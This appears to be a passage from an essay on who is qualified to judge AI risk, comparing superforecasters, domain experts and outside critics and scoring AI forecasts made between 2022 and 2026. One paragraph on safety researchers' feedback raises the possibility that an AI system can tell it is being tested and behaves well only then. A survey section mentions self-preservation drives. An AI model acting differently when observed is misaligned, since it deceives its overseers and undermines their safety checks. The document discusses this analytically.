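Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple models, but less confident that forecasters beat experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

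One project compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on 217 questions about infectious disease. The experienced forecasters were about 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues.

Private information sometimes gives forecasters a large advantage. In December 2021 US intelligence agencies were already warning that Russia might invade Ukraine. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion. Staff at AI companies can have a similar advantage when they have worked with a system that outsiders have not yet seen, at least on questions about what that system can do.

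Leech and Yagudin thought that expertise might improve forecasts more in machine learning than in politics, because predicting new abilities requires understanding how they arise. They were only 40% confident in this and had no direct evidence for it. The groups' record on AI questions that have since resolved is a better test.

*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that tested whether academic knowledge helps people predict social trends. Teams of scientists received more than three years of monthly US data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first round, 86 teams forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months into that period, 120 teams took part in a second round, in which they could use newer data.

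The researchers compared the forecasts with three crude methods: predicting the historical average, assuming a random walk from the latest figure, and extending a straight-line trend. On average the scientists did no better than these methods, and in the first round they did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Past data may have been an unusually poor guide during this first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the crude methods relied on past data too.

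The average hides a difference between teams that is relevant to AI disputes. Teams could forecast subjects outside their own field, but those with published expertise in the subject were more accurate. Interdisciplinary teams were also more accurate, as were teams that used simpler models and relied on past data, two habits that forecasters recommend to everyone.

### Whether forecasting skill lasts

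About 70% of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, roughly the top 2% of forecasters each year, kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. As a group, they stayed highly accurate for two years running. If they had merely been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average the following year.

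Some of this persistence could have come from the project putting them in elite teams with one another. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later competition in which the organisers assigned people to research groups at random. They found that intelligence tests helped to identify good forecasters at the start, when nobody had a record, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in. A long list of scored forecasts is generally a better guide to a person's judgement than credentials, provided the questions resemble the one at hand.

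Forecasting skill is real but modest. Harford cites an index from ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Answering 50% to every question scores 50 on this index, and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. The best AI forecasters score 68.8, although they answered different questions. A six-point lead is valuable to someone making hundreds of decisions, but it is much too small to settle a dispute in which one side's estimate is eight times the other's.

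### What each group could have learned about AI

Claims about AI differ greatly in how soon, and how clearly, people find out that they were wrong.

| Kind of claim | Feedback | Who could have learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| A system will reach a certain benchmark score | Quick and clear | Machine-learning researchers; forecasters who follow AI |
| A training method makes systems behave safely | Quick in tests, but sometimes misleading | Safety researchers, mainly about behaviour in tests |
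| A government will pass a law this year | Clear within months | Policy specialists; superforecasters |
| AI will raise productivity or replace workers | Slow, and mixed with other causes | Economists, from a few earlier technologies |
| AI will cause human extinction | None that anyone could use | Nobody |

Machine-learning researchers get the best feedback of any group. They train a system, test it and get a score, often many times a year. This should teach them which methods work and which results look suspicious, but not necessarily how to predict when progress will happen, because a researcher can run a thousand experiments without ever writing down a probability and checking it later.

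Safety researchers can learn how training changes behaviour, but some of their feedback may wrongly confirm their judgements. If a system can tell it is being tested, it may behave well in the test and differently in use, and each pass will then give the researcher unwarranted confidence. Feedback can also mislead in the other direction, because a researcher who fixes a fault before release never learns whether it would have done harm, and critics see only that no harm occurred.

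Economists have to wait years for evidence and then separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, wars and everything else that affects output and employment. They can study how electricity and computers spread, but there are only a few such cases.

Superforecasters have learned how often political and economic conditions change within a few months, how far to move on new evidence, and how to avoid overconfidence. These skills are useful on almost any question. But superforecasters can't have learned from their scores whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of the probability of extinction, because a difference that small barely affects a score.

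Experience could not have trained either side's intuitions about extinction. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and people can sometimes reason their way to a correct answer about something new. An astronomer can predict the return of a newly discovered comet using laws that others have tested on many other objects. No theory of that quality supports the arguments about AI extinction, but parts of them rest on testable findings, and a critic has to understand those findings to judge whether they support the conclusion.

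## How much of a field a critic must know

A critic can find a real mistake in an argument about AI risk, such as an arithmetic error, without being able to train a neural network. But a critic who concludes that the whole argument fails has to understand every part she rejects, and readers need some way to tell whether she does.

### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classify expertise by what people can do with it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as running its experiments or extending its theory. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work as the field's members do, without being able to do the work. People acquire it mostly by talking to specialists for a long time. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) point out in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that peer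 reviewers, review committees and interdisciplinary teams use it to communicate. Specialist journalists also use it this way.

Referred expertise is skill carried over from another field. The manager of a large physics project can't do the work of every team, but she has done similar work and knows what it involves. Collins and Evans think this makes her a better manager. They also warn that scientists who comment on distant fields usually rely on simplified accounts of how those fields work.

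Outside methodologists rely heavily on referred expertise, which is expertise from one field applied to another. A physicist who has built many models will recognise one with too many adjustable parameters, whatever its subject, but she has no similar advantage in judging whether a model's assumptions about AI research are realistic.

Formal qualifications are a poor guide to how much a critic knows. When the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers, partly because the farmers didn't speak the language of science. Yet the farmers knew a great deal about how their flocks grazed and where the rainwater went. AIDS activists in San Francisco learned the language of science, and researchers then let them into discussions of how to run drug trials. Like the farmers, an outsider who uses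 AI terms clumsily may have a good point.

### The imitation test

Collins tested interactional expertise on himself. He had first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences. He still couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test. A physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

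He took a harder test in 2015, after several years of going to about one meeting a year. It had eight new questions, and more people answered them. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists with no special knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
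| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the specialists, and one of them had attended the specialists' seminars and read their papers for review committees. They still did only slightly better than the social scientists. A machine-learning researcher who has never worked on safety may be in a similar position when she comments on it.

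The social scientists who marked the answers gave everyone about the same score. A reader new to a field should therefore not expect to pick out the real experts by how expert they sound.

Collins also learned from the test that his knowledge was out of date. He was sure the physicists had wrongly answered a question about building detectors underground. His own answer had been right ten years earlier, when physicists worried about wind changing the density of the air, but they had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. AI research changes much faster, so a critic's knowledge of it can go out of date sooner.

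Collins was also losing his sense of whose claims to take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published a paper that an outsider would have thought might win a Nobel prize. When Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with his colleagues. Outsiders can waste a lot of effort refuting people specialists already ignore.

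These were small tests of one man, Collins, who helped to run them. They measured whether he understood the field, not whether he could find its mistakes. Collins says he came to like the physicists and their project. Someone who spends years learning to talk like AI safety researchers may also pick up their assumptions. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had much less time to learn the language or pick up the assumptions.

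### Ballantyne's argument against epistemic trespassing

Epistemic trespassing means passing judgement in a field without the evidence or skills needed to answer its questions. The philosopher Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers ran trials and found that the doses didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud.

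Most trespassing is harder to spot, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. To explain the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for instance, scientists need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. To answer a question reliably, a person needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.
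2. For a hybridized question, the evidence or the skills come from more than one field.
3. An expert in just one of those fields will often lack something that the others supply.
4. Forming a confident judgement without it is neither reliable nor responsible, even if the judgement happens to be true.
5. An expert who realises she has done this therefore has reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence.
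6. Good defences are rare.

An outside critic may lack the field's evidence, its skills, or both. A statistician may be able to analyse an AI company's test results but never have seen them. An economist may have read the same safety papers as the specialists but be unable to tell which experiments were badly designed. A political forecaster who has read nothing about machine learning lacks both the evidence and the skills.

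Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should either learn the other field or give confident answers only to narrower questions. He doesn't object to them investigating whatever they like. He also allows conditional claims, so an economist could say what would happen to wages if AI learned to do all office work, without saying whether it will.

He considers three defences. A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology. She might say that her own evidence already settles the question, but then it is hard to explain why the experts are still arguing. Or she might say that her skills transfer to the new field, which is the defence outside methodologists usually have in mind.

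Psychologists have found that skills transfer less easily than people expect. Children in Brazil could do sums while selling snacks in the street but failed at similar sums on paper. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he added the numbers to get 36 because that was what you did in problems like this.

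Expertise in one field sometimes helps in another. When historians and high-school students tried to reconstruct a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents, specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still beat the students. A good forecaster might have a similar advantage over ordinary people on AI questions. Ballantyne thinks the forecaster should demonstrate that advantage with a track record in the new field before relying on it.

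Forecasters could draw a better defence from one of his own analogies. A mechanic who has run a quick, reliable test for an engine fault doesn't need to run a slower one. Superforecasters could say that base rates and trend lines are their quick test, so they can skip the details of machine learning. But they can only check whether that test works by using it on questions that resolve.

The argument applies equally to AI researchers. A safety researcher who is sure that governments will react too late is making a claim about political science, which is outside their field. If each step toward catastrophe requires different knowledge, hardly anyone is entitled to much confidence about the final probability. That is a reason to treat any estimate as tentative, but readers can't infer from it whether 3% is too high or too low.

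### When outsiders should speak anyway

In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are to it. On his account, trespassers do wrong even when they don't realise they are trespassing. It seems to follow that a famous scientist does more harm than an anonymous blogger who makes the same bad argument. Readers can protect themselves by asking what they would think of the argument if it were unsigned.

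Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define a field's boundaries. If safety researchers could claim AI catastrophe as their own field, an economist who doubted that companies would adopt AI quickly would be trespassing, even though economists study how companies adopt technology.

A new danger may also change what outsiders ought to do. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields should normally defer to specialists on a subject like vaccination, but that behaviour that would be irresponsible in that case might have been obligatory with the coronavirus. AI catastrophe is more like the coronavirus, because specialists have no long-established findings about it for others to defer to.

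Outsiders can also notice mistakes that a whole field shares. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman points out that a research community may overlook evidence because it excludes certain viewpoints, or may exaggerate its results to attract money. Its members will often be the last to notice. Outsiders also catch simpler errors, as titotal and others did in the LEAP report.

In *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), Gerken argues that a scientist who makes claims about a collaborator's field can seriously hamper their work but may also improve it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that people who trespass on another field in this way have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. But they say a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates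 very seriously. This standard seems about right for AI risk. A critic is free to reject the safety researchers' conclusions, but she should know which of her objections they have already tried to answer.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't judge herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have, and some are much more useful than others in disputes about AI risk.

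| Evidence | How usable it is for AI risk |
|---|---|
| The arguments each side makes | Useful where a layperson can check a step or see who answers whose objections |
| How many other experts agree | Weak, because experts disagree and often influence each other |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Useful for technical claims; nobody awards credentials in AI catastrophe |
| Interests and biases | Often easy to find, but both sides have them |
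| Track records | The best evidence on claims that resolve soon; unavailable for extinction |

Laypeople can learn something from a debate between experts even when they can't judge its technical claims. If one expert rebuts each of her opponent's points and he never rebuts hers, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that she knows more. He puts less trust in quick and fluent answers, which may only show that someone is good at debating.

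Counting experts is risky because a second opinion may add nothing to the first. Suppose Xavier believes a claim. Yasmin's agreement is extra evidence only if:

P(Yasmin agrees | Xavier believes it, and it is true) > P(Yasmin agrees | Xavier believes it, and it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely, and Xavier is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that he believes it should raise her estimate to 67%. If Yasmin copies Xavier nine times out of ten whether he is right or wrong, her agreement leaves the estimate at 67%. If Yasmin instead checks the claim herself, and would agree with him 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement should raise the estimate to 80%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's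 formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge today may become easy to check later. Most people can't now judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. The same is true of a prediction about what AI will be able to do next year.

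*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that laypeople can't apply these criteria reliably. A layperson may distrust one expert because of his financial interests but lack the expertise to judge whether the other expert's interests are less of a problem. This is a serious objection to comparing experts' motives or credentials, but a weaker one to relying on facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a dated forecast came true or whether a critic described her opponent's view correctly.

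### Four checks on a critic

How much a critic needs to know depends on how much she claims. To show someone has miscalculated a median, she needs only the data and the formula. If she says AI could never cause a catastrophe, she needs to understand every step toward catastrophe that she says would fail. Four checks help show whether she knows enough, and a reader can make most of them without knowing the field.

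One check is whether the critic can state the argument in a form that its author accepts. The author's reply, if there is one, will usually make this clear. Passing the check shows that the critic understands the argument, but doesn't show that she is right. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration passed it, yet at least one must have been badly wrong about the risk.

The critic should also address the current version of the argument. Someone who still gives 5% as Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, for instance, is out of date, because Carlsmith has since raised it. So is a critic who draws conclusions about the latest systems from tests of an old chatbot, or who raises an objection that Gowers would put in his first layer without mentioning the standard reply.

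It is a good sign if someone from the field has read the critic's draft. Ballantyne argues that an outsider has more reason to believe her answer if a colleague in the field has tested it and thinks it sounds right. He admits that she may not be able to tell whether her colleague's views are typical. This is a large problem in AI, because a machine-learning researcher who thinks the risk is negligible will object to different things than a safety researcher will. The most useful reviewer is one who disagrees with the critic's conclusion.

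Finally, it matters whether the critic says where her competence ends. The physicist who criticised the forecasting model in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, could check its equations without being an authority on how AI companies do research. A disclaimer is not always enough, though. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses who testify outside their field are still trespassing even if they say they aren't speaking as experts. Public debate doesn't need such a strict rule, but an economist who admits to knowing little about neural networks still oversteps if she then argues at length about what they will never do.

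### What AI experts know about AI safety

AI researchers can fail these checks too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew four ideas from the AI safety literature. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

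| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem: how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: how to supervise systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: systems with different goals tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival | 63% | 21% |
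| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Unfamiliar terms were also common within machine learning itself, where 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard textbook topic.

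People who knew the safety literature were somewhat more worried. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well thought we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the overall link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

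*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says Field showed that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to safety ideas than others. A correlation can't show that, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field did run a small experiment that could have helped. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the reading had an effect. (A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.)

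The sample also limits what the survey can show. Only about 10% of those contacted replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Familiarity may also have grown since the survey.

Even so, the survey is a good reason to ask what a machine-learning researcher has read before giving her opinion on catastrophe extra weight. But the safety researchers surveyed knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the more difficult machine-learning concepts, and specialists in many fields have misused statistics. Field didn't ask anyone about economics or government, where most AI researchers are outsiders, whether or not they work on safety.

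## How specialists and generalists have done on AI forecasts that can be scored

Someone can know a field's literature well and still be bad at predicting what will happen in it. Since 2022, researchers have scored several large sets of AI forecasts, so readers can check who was right. Most of the questions were about what AI systems would be able to do by a certain date. The results therefore help mainly in judging claims about capability, the first link in the chain to catastrophe, and help a little with deployment, the second.

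### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% extinction forecasts, ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its biology results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The company Good Judgment helped recruit the superforecasters. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams warns that the biology experts were unlikely to be representative of their field, because some of these channels would have reached people who already worried about catastrophe.

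Participants first answered alone and then argued in teams. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

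| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
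| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. Both gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

One way to measure the experts' lead is to divide the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the superforecasters gave it. If one person gave an event a 20% chance and another gave it 10%, and it happens, that is two-to-one evidence for the first person's view over the second's. The experts' lead was between two to one and four to one on each question. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be very strong evidence if the questions were independent. They weren't, because language models improved faster than people expected, and that affected all four answers. It is safer to treat the results as one surprise, which puts the experts ahead by roughly two or three to one.

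Part of the explanation may be that participants expected spending to grow slowly, which would also have led them to expect slower progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The superforecasters forecast yearly spending growth of 6.4% to 11% and the experts forecast 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91.4%. The experts' range combines AI specialists with the tournament's other experts, because so few specialists answered these questions.

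### Equal accuracy across all subjects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were scored together. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

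The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy on the AI questions and hurt it on the climate questions. The AI experts may have seen something the superforecasters missed, or they may just have expected a lot from the technology they work on, as specialists often do. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to tell.

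The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule. Many of the questions suited the rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But the no-change rule must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply.

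Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of participants' answers improved it by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But the evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that they beat the trend.

### A panel that started in 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before most people had used a chatbot, so their mistakes may be a poor guide to how the groups forecast AI now. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. It surveys more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members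 of the public.

Every month the panel answers questions on a theme, such as science, jobs, robotics or security. Some questions are about test scores within a year or two, and others are about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Participants also explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds.

Economists on the panel made forecasts similar to those of people at AI companies. Among 408 comparisons between types of expert, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. People within each profession disagreed a great deal, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A reader can therefore infer very little about a critic's forecasts from her profession alone.

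AI has already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast five years early. The set had only 15 problems, so the jump came from solving only a few more. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the leading models before it had solved three between them.

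FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought AI would essentially solve it by the end of 2030. The best AI score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

The panel also forecast the time horizon, a measure produced by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds a given share of the time. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos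 model.

People who study these trends for a living have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best system at the time managed about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months after it, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low. She cautioned that the 12-hour estimate was imprecise because METR had few tasks that long, and that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra now works at METR, so inside knowledge doesn't prevent this kind of error.

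### Superforecasters have caught up with the experts

In the panel's earlier rounds, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but when they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. This was still true in December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026 the superforecasters' timelines were as short as the experts' or shorter.

| Question, April–May 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
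|---|---|---|
| Year when AI achieves 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year when this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |

The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

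In 2025, superforecasters and experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Nine months later, the average rating had risen by 0.39 points among the superforecasters and by 0.20 points among the experts. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest outcome had also risen, from 7 to 8.

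This is how good forecasters should behave, because frequent updating was one of the habits that made them accurate in Tetlock's tournaments. It also means that the 2022 figures no longer represent what superforecasters think about AI progress. A critic who cites superforecasters' doubts about how quickly AI will improve should use a recent survey. (Their estimates of catastrophe are a separate matter.)

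### Younger AI enthusiasts did well on benchmarks

The most accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks came from an open survey rather than from superforecasters or senior experts. The survey asked about AI in 2025 and ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports 421 respondents. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some experience in AI, but four-fifths of these had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

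| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

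During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. This made the job easier for later respondents, but the median forecast was still impressive. Todd, who later joined LEAP and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted in August 2025 that the score would be 32% at the end of 2026. At least seven months before him, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had predicted a higher score for the end of 2025.

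The respondents were probably more interested in AI than a typical professional and more inclined to expect fast progress. That expectation would have helped them in a year of fast progress, whether or not they had good judgement. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate.

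They did less well on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would have given about $19 billion.

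The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did so within the year. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they missed how much models could help people with little training.

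### Biologists and superforecasters made the same mistake

Specialists in biology also underestimated how capable AI would be. In a study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Both groups thought AI wouldn't reach these levels until at least 2030. Work by the institute with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, indicated that AI had already reached some of them.

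The biologists could judge better than almost anyone what a system with these abilities might let an attacker do. The median expert thought that if AI matched the expert teams, the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. But predicting when AI would pass the test required knowledge of AI, a field in which the biologists were also outsiders. They thought the abilities they were worried about were years away, when some already existed. That mistake about dates does not discredit their view of the danger.

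### Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics

The largest error in any of these surveys came from AI researchers. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. According to Todd, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of those seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The announcement came about 28 years before the researchers' median date. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

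FrontierMath also includes 49 problems that mathematicians had not been able to solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of them and people working with AI had solved another five. One of the ten was among the three whose solution would count as a breakthrough.

LEAP's experts were less pessimistic than the researchers in the 2024 survey. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 30% or less. Many of those with low estimates relied on a base rate of one solved problem out of seven in the 25 years since the prize was announced. But that rate measured how quickly human mathematicians solve these problems, and the question was whether AI would soon start working on them too. Forecasters who ignored the base rate weren't careless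 if they had good reason to think the past cases no longer applied.

Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

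### Todd's comparison of the groups

In an October 2026 comparison, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, but that AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. That estimate is generous to some of them. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not do in any general sense.

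Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He therefore has an interest in concluding that AI wasn't overhyped, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he also scored his own forecasts and was fairly hard on himself. Of his formal forecasts for the panel, three were within the range he gave and two were much too low.

Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts that other forecasters may have made too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate that had begun the year before or return to the older, slower one. Todd often picked a figure halfway between them, but the faster rate continued. He also projected low scores by adding percentage points instead of multiplying, which makes forecasts too low. An improvement from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%,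 not 12%.

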